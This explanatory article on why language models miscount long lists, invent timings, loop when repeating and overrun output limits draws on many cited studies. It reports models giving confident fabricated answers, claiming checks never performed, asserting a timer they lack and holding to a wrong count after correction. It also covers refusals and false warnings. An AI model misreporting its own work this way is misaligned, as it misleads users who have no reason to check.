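# How language models should respond to simple requests they cannot reliably carry out

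## What counts as a simple request a model cannot reliably carry out

Large language models fail at some requests that take one line to state and that a patient person could carry out with a pencil. Counting a long run of identical items is the clearest example. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Stanford engineers Dai and Fan (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash the letter a 297 times, separated by commas, and asked for the count in words. It replied "one hundred ninety-seven", which is exactly 100 too few. Of the 62 wrong answers the model gave in this format once the lists grew too long for it, 31 were short by exactly 100.

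The reply gave no sign that the count might be wrong, but the model had been told to give only the number. Models also offer assurances unprompted. Another model in the same study, given 37 items to count, answered 36 and wrote in its working that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", though the working contained no counting.

Deployed assistants have done much the same with users. In April 2026 a clip spread on TikTok in which a user called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile, then said about five seconds later that he was back. ChatGPT gave him a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds, according to Business Report's *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* reported that when an interviewer showed the clip to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he called it "a known issue" and guessed that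 it would take "another year" for timing to work well. The voice model could not start a timer. Yet when Husk played Altman's remarks to ChatGPT, it replied "I definitely have a time capability". He then claimed to run another mile, again within seconds, and it gave him a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

A system that produces likely text will produce a likely time for a mile, and both times in the clip are likely. Business Report concluded that someone had programmed ChatGPT to lie, but the clip doesn't require that explanation.

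### How a model reads and writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In most of its training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. To write a reply, the software around the model picks a token using the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model can therefore keep a running total only in the text or in what it computes from the text.

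At each position, attention lets the model draw on information from earlier positions, giving more weight to those relevant to the current prediction. It works well for finding one distinctive item far back in a long document, but it has much less information to tell positions apart when hundreds of them hold the same token.

Every model has two token limits. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, and its median was a million for the 2026 releases that Dai and Fan measured. The output limit is the most tokens a model may write in one reply, and it can be far lower. Users cannot infer from either limit how far a model can count.

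Many models also write reasoning, text that works through a problem before the answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning for each count in the test above, so haste does not explain the missing hundred. Finally, a model may be able to make a tool call, a structured message that gets a program, such as a code interpreter, to do something for it. Timing and counting are both natural uses for tool calls.

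### Easy for a person, hard for a model

People tend to judge how hard a request is by how hard they would find it. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues made an early, general argument that this is a poor guide to language models. They reasoned that a model trained mostly to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common the answer is ought not to matter.

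"Embers of Autoregression" tested five models on eleven tasks and found, as predicted, that they were less accurate when the task or the correct answer was less common in text. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. It decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the hidden message was probable and 13% when it was not. It miscounted a list of 29 items, a number much rarer in ordinary text than 30. It also did well at shifting each letter of a message by 13 places but badly at shifting by 12, although a person who can do one can do the other just as well. The 13-place shift is over a hundred times more common online.

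McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks are harder than others for a model, not that any of them were impossible. They mostly used the simplest prompts, without reasoning, and their models (GPT-4, Claude 3 and others of that period) are no longer in use, so the percentages don't describe current models. The general point has held up better. When the models in Dai and Fan's 2026 study lose count badly, their wrong answers cluster at round numbers, roughly as one would expect if a model that has lost count falls back on common numbers. Still, 197 is not a round number, so the frequency of the answer in ordinary text cannot be the full explanation.

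### Three reasons for failure

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many such cases and sorts them by scope into failures built into the architecture, weaknesses in particular domains, and performance that changes with small changes to the input. Counting belongs in more than one of these categories, because models generally fail at it and because replacing the commas in a list with section signs cut one model's counting limit from 89 items to 19. Sorting by cause is more useful for deciding how a model should respond, and three causes cover most of the requests discussed here.

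One way a model can fail at a simple request is by losing track of a quantity. In a list of 297 a's, each a adds one to the total, but none shows what the total is. A note such as "150 so far" does not help much either, because the items are identical and nothing in the list shows which one was the 150th. Dai and Fan found that a model that lost count of letters at around 90 could follow a chain of roughly 300 links from one named word to the next, where each step had a label.

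A model can also lose its place in a text. To copy a long table exactly, the model must keep finding the point it has reached in the original, and in repetitive material many points look alike. When two models copied a long run of identical items, one began to drop whole blocks after a few hundred items and the other began to duplicate them. The experiment did not show whether the errors came from reading the original, keeping position or deciding when to stop.

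Some simple requests require more text than a model can produce in one reply. People have been asking ChatGPT to count aloud to a million since at least April 2024, and videos of the attempt went viral in August 2025, according to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Count To 1 Million*. Each step is trivial, but even at one token per number the count would fill a context window of a million tokens, and no ordinary reply comes near that length. Reasoning can also use up the space that the answer needs. Dai and Fan capped replies at 8,192 tokens, and 2,041 of their 45,287 trials hit the cap before any answer appeared.

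Some requests involve more than one of these causes, and a few involve none. Asking for the number of e's in "seventeen" is a counting task, made harder because the model may receive the word as one or two tokens rather than as separate letters. The mile run involves none of these causes. The voice model had no clock, and handling text more carefully would not have helped. The request belongs with the others because it looked the same to the user, who asked for something simple and got a precise, invented answer.

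Missing knowledge is a separate problem. A model that cannot give a minor official's birthday lacks a fact, whereas the prompt contained the whole list of 297 letters. Refusal on safety grounds is also separate, because nobody objects to the tasks considered here. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may be able to explain it, but its developer has trained it not to.

### The possible responses

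Faced with a list of several hundred identical items, a model has five options:

- Answer plainly. It gives a number and nothing else, which is right for a list of twelve.
- Answer with a warning. It gives a number and adds that the number may be off, preferably by how much.
- Do part and say so. It counts the first forty items, for example, and states where it stopped.
- Use a tool. It has a program do the counting, which works only if the list reaches the program intact.
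- Decline. It tells the user that it cannot do this reliably, and ideally what would work instead.

A model can choose wrongly even when a good option is available. In *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, Landymore (2026) describes how Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2026 how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three instead of four, spelled the word out letter by letter, and stuck to three through several rounds of correction. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice model, GPT-Live-1, could have delegated the question to a stronger model but did not. When Husk asked why repeated pushback from a user would not trigger delegation, the employee conceded that it was a good point.

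A model can also decline a request well or badly. Republic World's *Count to One Million* covered a clip in which ChatGPT declined to count to one million, saying that it would take days and would not be useful. Only the first reason concerns what the system can do. The user had already replied that he was unemployed and had the time, and telling him that the count would not benefit him did not tell him whether ChatGPT could produce it.

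### Silent failures and false warnings

A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that a model gives without any sign that there may be a problem. The count of 197 and the ten-minute mile were both silent failures. Such errors are worse than their size suggests because the user has no reason to check. They matter even more when the model works as an agent on a long task with little supervision, because later steps build on the bad result. Dai and Fan treat this as a safety issue and argue against trusting long autonomous work based on benchmark scores alone.

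The opposite error is a false warning, where the model warns about or refuses a task it would have done correctly. A model that attached a caveat to every number would never fail silently, but its users would soon stop reading the caveats.

A model that cannot do a task reliably may still get it right sometimes, so it is not always clear which error a given reply would have been. In 284 of Dai and Fan's 296 measurements, the model gave an exact count at some length beyond its first mistake. One model that usually failed past 132 items gave the right total for a list of 198, after abandoning its tally at 93 and noting that it had no precise way to verify the figure. A warning on that answer would have been false, but a policy of warning on lists of that length would have been sensible because the model got most of them wrong. Judging a model's warnings therefore takes many trials.

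### Limits that persist and move

Models that can solve much harder problems still have these limits. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had resolved the Kakeya conjecture and disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*). Yet in Dai and Fan's tests, leading models from the same year lost count of the letter a, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at a little over 300 items and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at around 100. These tests ran with tools switched off, and a product that passes the list to a code interpreter may do far better.

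The voice clips are weaker evidence on this point than they seem. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that the voice mode of that spring ran on a much older and weaker model than most people assumed. Its stated knowledge cutoff was April 2024. The September clip did not show OpenAI's best model either, although the assistant's answer to Husk was that it was running on GPT-6. The clips do show that ordinary users encounter these failures in a current product and cannot easily tell which model answered them.

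The limits also change between versions, and sometimes they fall. Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but its successor, Opus 4.7, could count only to about 157. Most models can now give the number of r's in "strawberry", a question they were once known for getting wrong, though Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* raised the possibility that developers had simply trained them on it. GPT-Live-1 got it wrong in the week of its release in July 2026, three months after Altman's estimate of a year. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) promised "a better sense of time" and the ability to call tools. By 15 October the company had begun to replace the model with GPT-Live-1.1, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

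Any figure for what a model can count or copy needs a model name and a date, and even the name can be wrong. Dai and Fan ran their counting test through a reseller that offered a range of Claude models. All eight they tested lost count at the same point and made nearly identical mistakes. The operator later confirmed that it was serving a single model under all eight names.

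## Why exact counting breaks down

Dai and Fan measured counting with a prompt that is hard to misunderstand. It asks the model to count exactly how many times the letter a occurs in the comma-separated sequence that follows, and to return a single integer. The first sequence has one letter and each later one is a letter longer, with one attempt at each length. Only the exact number is marked correct. An earlier version of their paper had another title and covered fewer models, so figures quoted from it may differ.

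### Finding the boundary

The obvious measure of a model's limit is the length at which it first gets the count wrong. That is a poor measure, because models make isolated slips well before they lose count, and the more lengths one tries, the sooner a slip turns up. Dai and Fan fit the whole record instead. They assume that the model is right at some rate p₁ up to a certain length and at a lower rate p₂ beyond it, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below. For every possible cut between the two, they calculate how well those rates explain the record:

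log-likelihood = c₁ ln p₁ + w₁ ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + w₂ ln(1 − p₂)

Here c₁ and w₁ are the numbers of right and wrong answers up to the cut, c₂ and w₂ are the same counts after it, and each rate is the share of right answers on its side. The cut with the highest value is the counting capacity. Suppose a model is right at every length up to 50 except 31, and wrong at every length from 51 to 70 except 60. The first-error rule would put its limit at 31, while the fit puts it at 50, with p₁ at 0.98 and p₂ at 0.05.

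Two rates always fit a record at least as well as one, so Dai and Fan declare a boundary only if the second rate improves the fit by more than ln n, where n is the number of attempts. They stop testing a model once its accuracy beyond the cut is clearly below one half. The boundary can also be used to test whether a model's warnings come at the right lengths.

Exact scoring makes it hard for a model to reach a high measured capacity by guessing. A model that knew the total only roughly and picked at random among four values around the right one would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting most of 49 lengths right. The measurement is still noisy. When Dai and Fan repeated scans around the boundary in nine models, the results had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of capacity, but a single full scan can differ by 20% to 30% from others of the same model. Claude Sonnet 5 usually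 lost count at around 90 items, but in one repeat it lost count at 64. Small differences between two models therefore mean little.

### How far models count

Dai and Fan tested 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements. The test could go up to 3,000 items, but the median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The median model lost count after reading 0.045% of the text its context window could hold.

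| Release year | Models | Median counting capacity | Median context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 82 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 77 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

From 2023 to 2026, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold while context windows grew about 80-fold. The 2023 figure is based on only four models, so the exact ratio is uncertain. From 2024 to 2026, capacity doubled while windows grew about eightfold. In both periods, the amount of text a model accepts is a poor guide to how far it can count. Newer models do not reliably do better either. The drop between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 has lasted, and Opus 5 reached only 179 at best.

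Models lose count abruptly. In ten models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% as the list grew by about one tenth of the model's capacity. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items but at most 20% of the time at 345. GPT-5's accuracy fell by the same amount over 9 items. A user who gets perfect counts on a few short lists and then tries a longer one therefore sees no gradual decline as a warning.

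### The same model with a different symbol

A counting program works equally well whatever the items are, but language models do much better with some symbols and separators than with others. When section signs replaced commas, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 89 items to 19 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 370 to 42, while Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly changed (351 and 349). Even the choice of letter can matter. GPT-4.1 counted 55 a's but 101 b's.

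Dai and Fan tested 16 models on eleven combinations of symbol and separator to see how much counting capacity depends on the model. The model accounted for 77% of the variance in capacity (measured on a log scale) and the combination for 6%. The rest was a mix of scan noise and effects specific to one model with one combination. Models that count well with one combination therefore mostly count well with the others. But the 77% is partly due to how widely these models differ in capacity. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, the model accounted for only 39% of the variance and the symbols for 30%.

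The number of tokens in the list does not explain why some symbols are harder to count than others. Within each model, tokens per item accounted for about 1% of the variation. For one model, the section sign added only a tenth of a token per item but reduced the model's counting capacity by three quarters. Dai and Fan did not find out why particular symbols are hard.

### Wrong answers that look right

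Wrong counts fall into two patterns. In one, the error stays constant as the list grows, and is usually a few items but sometimes 50 or 100. In the other, the model gives the same round number for lists of many different lengths.

Dai and Fan checked whether the errors of exactly 100 came from writing out a number with several digits. They asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for the count as a plain integer, in words, and as separate digits. With plain integers, 32 of its 47 wrong answers past the boundary were exactly 100 too low, and with separate digits 42 of 58 were. They then asked for the last digit alone, which an error of exactly 100 would leave unchanged, and the model was right in 233 of 240 attempts on lists of up to 479 items. The format of the answer does not cause the error, though a slip somewhere in the model's reasoning might.

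A mistake like this is convincing because a count of 197 for a list of 297 is roughly the right size and ends in the right digit, and few people could tell the two lists apart at a glance. Round answers are believable because people often make lists of 50 or 100 things.

Sometimes the reply also has the wrong format, which at least hints to the user that something went wrong. Of the 45,287 replies, 3,887 (8.6%) were not the single integer the prompt had asked for, and these were concentrated beyond the boundary. More than half were blank, mostly because reasoning had used up the output limit. Another 1,401 contained step-by-step counting or an explanation, and 41 repeated the list. One model, given 97 items, answered 87 and added a stray remark telling someone to try again.

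However, a broken format doesn't reliably indicate a wrong count. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it would count 55 items one by one, contrary to instructions, and then gave the right number. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the format in 35% of its attempts, though it could count further than almost any other model.

### What reasoning adds

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change in counting capacity of zero, although reasoning might be expected to help in the way tally marks help a person who loses count. The median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

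In 16 of the 77, the reasoning hit the token limit before wrong answers had established a boundary. Dai and Fan reran those with four times the limit, which moved the median change from zero to one item, but ten still had no definite boundary. A few older DeepSeek models benefited greatly from reasoning, counting 10 to 15 items without it and at least 70 with it. All the comparisons used medium reasoning effort, so higher settings might still help.

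The reasoning text itself helps to explain the poor return. Dai and Fan classified the text behind 697 wrong answers, with help from a language model, and found that in 434 the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. They sorted the failures roughly as follows:

- In 247, the model wrote out its own copy of the list, or a numbered sequence, and counted that. About half of these stopped at a round total. Others ran on past the end, including one that reached 1,000 before noting that this had been a simulation and that it still had to count the actual string.
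- In 195, the model recounted until its tokens ran out, or reached a number that never made it into the answer.
- In 151, there was a real count with a slip in it. The model might misjudge the size of the last group, or correctly observe that there is one more item than there are commas and then guess the number of commas.
- In 104, there was no real counting to check. The model named a number at the outset and every later check agreed with it, or it described a method without carrying it out.

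These numbers are rough because some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, and even the full text may not reflect what the model computed. Still, they are some evidence that asking a model to double-check its count is a weak safeguard. Several "independent" methods in one reply all come from the same model and can repeat its first guess.

Past the boundary, correct answers used a median of about 2,100 reasoning tokens, wrong numbers 2,700, and replies with no number 6,400. Long reasoning is therefore no evidence of a careful count. These figures don't show that it causes errors, though, since harder lists may both need more tokens and produce more errors.

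Written notes help more when each step has its own text, as in the chain of named words. Dai and Fan also had three models apply a list of additions and subtractions to a starting number. Claude Sonnet 5 was still reliable with 320 updates, the longest list they tried.

### What theory predicts

Attention weights over earlier positions add up to one, so a model that attends equally to a run of identical items and nothing else gets the average of identical values. That average is the same for 40 items as for 400. To tell lengths apart, the model needs information about position or a token that differs from the rest.

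Suppose an attention head attends equally to n items and one distinct marker at the start. The marker's weight is then 1/(n + 1), which depends on the count. Going from 10 items to 11 changes that weight by about 0.0076, while going from 300 to 301 changes it by about 0.000011. Because models do their arithmetic with limited precision, neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as the list grows. Real models have many layers and other sources of information about position, so this example shows why long counts are difficult, not that they are impossible.

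Dai and Fan cite two 2024 papers on this difficulty. Barbero and colleagues traced counting and copying errors to internal states that become too similar when tokens repeat. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk found that transformers, the design behind most language models, need a suitable built-in way of handling position to count beyond the lengths they saw in training.

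In theory, though, a transformer that can write intermediate steps can compute far more than one that must answer at once, and this would include counting long lists. Commercial models also differ from the idealized ones in training, numerical precision and design. Dai and Fan conclude that no theoretical result establishes how far any of these models should be able to count, which is why they measured it. Failure at some length is unsurprising given the theory, but the theory did not predict the measured limits of 50 items for the median model, 627 for one model and 12 for another.

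### The count inside the model

To find out what happens to the count inside a model, Dai and Fan examined six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 20 to 120 billion parameters each. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and at every position each layer updates an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Dai and Fan fitted a linear formula to estimate the true count from the state at the end of the prompt, then tested it on counts they had left out of the fitting.

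On lists short enough for the model to count, this worked at every depth tested. The rounded estimate was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time in the early layers, depending on the model, and 20 to 50 percentage points less often by the last layer.

Past the boundary, the early-layer estimate still rose as the list grew, but more slowly. In five of the six models it rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 for each added item, and in the sixth it barely rose. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose in all six models. No layer examined gave the exact count more than 11% of the time. For a long list, the early layers therefore hold only a rough estimate of its length, rather than a correct count that the model fails to report. Even that estimate does not reach the output intact.

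A model may not use a quantity that can be read from its internal state. When Dai and Fan changed the readable count at the end of the prompt, the answer almost never changed. When they shifted the count at all the item positions in the middle layers, the answer moved in the same direction in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift. Beyond the boundary, it hardly moved. In the other three models, the answer did not move even on short lists, so the evidence for how those models arrive at an answer is only correlational.

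Another experiment shows how some models carry the count forward. Suppose a model has read 20 items, someone replaces the internal states of the last few with states from a list of 30, and 5 more items follow. The model should answer 35 if it relies on the transplanted states and 25 if it rereads the text. When the replacements covered the last eight to twelve items, gpt-oss-20b gave the answer expected from the transplanted states in 10 of 13 test cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. So in these models, the internal states for a short stretch at the end of the list can hold the running total.

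When a language model counts, the count is usually already inexact by the time it reaches the late part of the network that produces the answer. The same part produces the answer when the model copies a number from the prompt or looks one up in a list, so producing numbers does not seem to be the problem.

### Short lists can fail differently

Models can miscount even a short list of different items, though such items offer landmarks that identical ones lack. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues gave seven open-weight models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items in brackets. They reasoned that if counting fails because the input overloads the model, different models should fail in much the same way.

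The models miscounted in different ways. With lists of common English words, Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time for 10 words but only 5% of the time for 11, where it tended to answer 12. It was strongly biased toward even numbers. When OLMo 2 32B was wrong, its answers clustered on a few mid-range numbers and were usually too low. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low. Gemma 2 27B shared Qwen's bias toward even numbers, but the smaller Gemma 2 9B did not, so even a model's family does not reliably predict how it will miscount.

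Ait Hou and colleagues also looked for the true count in the models' internal states. When a model answered wrongly, a linear formula could still recover the right number 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% in a control with shuffled labels. For long lists of identical items, however, the exact count could no longer be recovered. On a short list, then, a model can form a usable count and still fail when it gives the answer.

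Even so, the recovered count has a limited range. A formula that Ait Hou and colleagues fitted on lists of up to 10 items gave about 10 for every longer list. They also found no simple repair. Reversing and weakening the output of one late component corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of mistake. In one test on Qwen, it fixed 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. However, having the model write out the items before giving the number raised accuracy to 97% or more in all three models they tried it on.

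These models were fairly old and had no examples to follow. In *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), each prompt included three worked examples, and most models tested, including Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion parameters or more, counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. The two studies used different models, items and prompts, so it is unclear what explains the different results.

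Counting the items in a short list is also a separate skill from finding the item at a given position, so a correct total is not good evidence that a model can do the latter. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter in a four-letter list 27% of the time.

### Letters inside words

Language models process text as tokens, which can hide the letters of a word such as "seventeen", so the model has to rely on what it learned about spelling in training.

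Models learn a good deal about spelling. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested small models, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions such as how many i's are in "distribution". The answer was always one, two or three, and most of the models did little better than chance. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. Yet a simple classifier could read the letter count from the models' internal states more than 80% of the time in most layers. The classifier did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

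Datta and colleagues then followed the probability of the right answer through the layers on questions the models got wrong. In the last layers, it fell relative to that of a default answer. In one Qwen model, three components in the last two layers shifted the balance against the right answer by about 4, 9 and 8 percentage points. Larger models and models further trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

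This resembles the short lists more than the long ones, since the information was there and the answer did not use it. But Datta and colleagues trained their classifier on thousands of words labelled with the right counts. Its success shows that the internal states contain enough information to work out the count, but not that the model had worked it out. They also tested only English words and made each model answer without reasoning first, so their results should not be taken to explain why a large current model fails.

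An earlier comparison suggests that letters can be much harder to count than words. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models on counting words and letters in paragraphs from Wikipedia. With one word to count in a short paragraph, all seven models reported on scored at least 95%. With one letter to count, OpenAI's o1 scored 100% and none of the others exceeded 30%. The scoring method, pass@5, normally gives credit if any of five attempts is right, so scores for single replies would have been lower.

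Malek and colleagues attribute the gap to tokenization, which is probably part of the cause, but the comparison does not isolate it. The letter task also requires higher counts, since a common letter may occur dozens of times in a paragraph where a given word occurs only a few times. GPT-4o scored 100% on the single word and 15% on the letter, and in Dai and Fan's test its capacity was only about 50 even for separate, identical items.

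Models also struggled to keep several totals at once. When Malek and colleagues asked for the counts of six words in a longer paragraph, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 30% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 40%. o1 still scored 95%, but it dropped below 40% with three or more words and much longer texts. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The later results also fit the pattern of errors increasing with more text and more totals.

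Outside of letter counting, models do not seem to miscount mainly because each item is split into too many tokens. Ait Hou and colleagues had seven models count lists of common words and lists of random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven counted the random strings more accurately. The random strings were also more distinctive, which may have helped, so tokenization could still contribute to the errors.

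### Does counting matter for longer work?

Dai and Fan chose counting because they think it may be the simplest case of an ability that long tasks require. They call this ability "task modeling", which means keeping a running summary that every step changes and no single piece of text records. An agent weighing the results of forty experiments, for example, would need it if no single result settled the question. The link to counting is their hypothesis, and they say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. They also acknowledge that a row of identical letters is an artificial test of only one kind of memory.

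Dai and Fan's main evidence is a correlation between how far a model can count and how long a task it can complete, as estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Across 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after allowing for general capability. Dai and Fan found it after screening 66 benchmarks, and it remained significant after they corrected for that screening. But when they predicted METR's estimates for models they had left out, adding counting capacity to general capability improved the predictions by an amount that could easily have been zero.

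Some cases also fit poorly. Across four Claude Opus releases, METR's estimate rose from 100 minutes to 719 while counting capacity stayed near 600. The later Opus models, whose capacity fell below 180, would be a good test, but METR's leaderboard did not include them.

A more direct experiment gave limited support. Dai and Fan had two models count while doing a second task, on the theory that the two tasks might draw on the same limited capacity. When the second task was following a chain of links, Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell by a third in all five repeats. A grid puzzle lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity by about a fifth, but they could not clearly separate that from the effect of a longer prompt. Another task had appeared to lower capacity in both models by about 30%, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test.

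## Repeating without end and writing to a set length

No model can repeat a word forever, because every model has an output limit. A model may also stop repeating the word long before it reaches that limit. After hundreds or thousands of copies, some models drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an early Llama model continued a run of the word "poem" for a few lines, then began a passage about industry and population growth in the 19th-century United States. It was soon repeating sentences from that passage.

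In the past, some models emitted text from their training data when asked to repeat something, which gives providers a separate reason to stop such replies.

### Why repetition turns into unrelated text

Yona and colleagues trace the drift to the special role of the first token. A model must distribute its attention even when nothing earlier in the text is useful, and most models put much of it on the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink, and models seem to need one to write fluently.

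In Llama 2, the sink forms in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token. Tokens in this layer mostly attend to earlier tokens rather than to themselves, but the first token has none before it, so it can only attend to itself. This gives it an internal state that is easy to tell from all the others. Soon afterwards, two neurons respond to this state by adding very large values to it, which causes later layers to give the token a lot of attention.

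The first step fails on a long run of copies. Nearly all the tokens that a token deep in the run attends to are copies of itself, so the averaging that helps to make long counts hard leaves it in much the same state as a single copy. The instruction at the start of the prompt gets a shrinking share of the attention. If attention were spread evenly, a ten-token instruction would get half the weight after ten copies and about 1% after a thousand. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run grows, the internal state of the last copy approaches that of the same token standing alone. The two neurons then amplify the copies as well, and the later layers treat each copy as if it were the first token.

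Several tests support this account. In Llama 2, the internal states of repeated words grew with the number of copies until they were about as large as the first token's. When Yona and colleagues switched off the two neurons and gave the model 1,200 repeats of the tokens in "Another one bites the dust", the large states of both the copies and the first token shrank. Switching off similar neurons in three other models had the same effect. A false sink appeared after about 450 copies in the first Llama model, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

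The proposed correction keeps the sink on the first token and blocks it everywhere else. While the model reads the prompt, a few lines of added code record how strongly the sink neuron responds at the second token, where there should be no sink. The code then holds the neuron at that value for the rest of the prompt and for everything the model writes. On five standard benchmarks, the correction changed the scores of three models by less than two points. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

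The evidence for what the neurons do is better than the evidence that the correction stops the drift. Switching the neurons off removes the large internal states, but the evidence for the correction is a few sample replies. Some words, including "dust", never produced a false sink in Llama 2, and the way the first layer picks out the first token was specific to that model. All of these models are small and old, so the thresholds are weak evidence of how long a current model would keep repeating a word before drifting.

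### Replies that do not stop

Models can also start repeating themselves without being asked. A model ends a reply by producing a special end token, and if another sentence is always more likely than that token, the reply continues until it reaches the output limit.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, treated repetition as a fallback for models that run out of knowledge. They gave open-weight models lists that were impossible to complete. One prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five, for the model to fill in. The smallest models mostly repeated answers they had already given, while larger models and those with more training repeated less and invented more. The same order appeared within single replies, where even the best models gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats.

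Adding randomness to the choice of tokens made loops rarer but invented content more common. This is worse for the user, who can easily spot a loop but may not notice an invented list entry. The study tested Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, mostly with prompts that pushed them to keep going, so it helps explain why loops happen but not how often they happen now.

More recent measurements cover long replies whether or not they loop. Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), in *BenchOverflow*, sent nine models 900 plainly worded requests, four times each, and capped every reply at 5,000 tokens. Some requests asked for 1,200 trivia questions, an infinite poem, or the numbers from 1 to 10,000 written out in words. All nine models wrote much longer replies to the 900 requests than to a sample of ordinary prompts. They hit the cap most often when the request named a huge length or when each item took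 many tokens to write.

Feiglin and colleagues describe this output as excessive, but someone who asks for 1,200 questions presumably wants a long reply. They measured how long the replies were, not whether they were what the user had asked for, and the cap hides whether a reply would have ended at 6,000 tokens or never. The study is therefore more useful as evidence of how models handle oversized requests. A language model judged which replies declined the request, in whole or in part:

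| Kind of request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text without end | 10.0% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| A very large stated length | 10.0% | 28.0% | 58.8% |
| Every item in a vast category | 73.0% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| The full text of a public-domain work | 5.0% | 80.5% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary prompts | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Endless text is the only request here that no system could fulfil, yet the models rarely declined it. That may be sensible, since a long poem is a fair response to a request for an infinite one. Some replies may also have mentioned the limit, because the judge did not count a reply as a refusal if it opened with a disclaimer and then attempted the task. Feiglin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's low refusal rates fit OpenAI's published guidance, which sometimes favours long outputs that people can use immediately.

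Some models declined the task, apologising that it would take too long, and offered a short version, but then wrote several thousand tokens. Such a warning doesn't help the user because it doesn't describe the reply that follows.

Adding a reminder to be concise to each prompt shortened the few runaway replies, but it also made most of the models give fewer full answers to ordinary prompts. On those prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reply fell from 647 tokens to 51, and its share of full answers fell from 93% to 55%. Claude Sonnet's share fell from 90% to 77%. GPT-5's share did not fall, but its replies still averaged 1,365 tokens, down from 1,933.

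### How much fits in one reply

It is often possible to tell that a request is too long by estimating how many tokens it needs. Take counting aloud from 1 to 100,000. Suppose that the model uses one token for each group of up to three digits, and one more for the comma or space after each number. The 999 numbers below 1,000 then take two tokens each, and the remaining 99,001 take three:

999 × 2 + 99,001 × 3 = 299,001 tokens

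OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the documentation page for an open-weight model from 2025, lists an output limit of 131,072 tokens. The count would reach that limit at around 44,000. In practice it would stop sooner, because the model's context window is also 131,072 tokens and must also hold the prompt and any reasoning.

| Count from 1 to | Tokens needed | Replies needed at 131,072 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
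| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 29,001 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 299,001 | at least 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,999,002 | at least 23 |

These figures are rough, since a model that splits numbers into single digits or writes them out in words would need more tokens. But the estimate only has to be good enough to tell 29,000 from 299,000. Knowing which limit applies matters more, because the service running a model can set a lower one. Under the 5,000-token cap that Feiglin and colleagues used, the same count would have stopped at about 2,000.

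A request that fits can still fail, because the model may lose its place or stop early.

### Writing to a requested number of words

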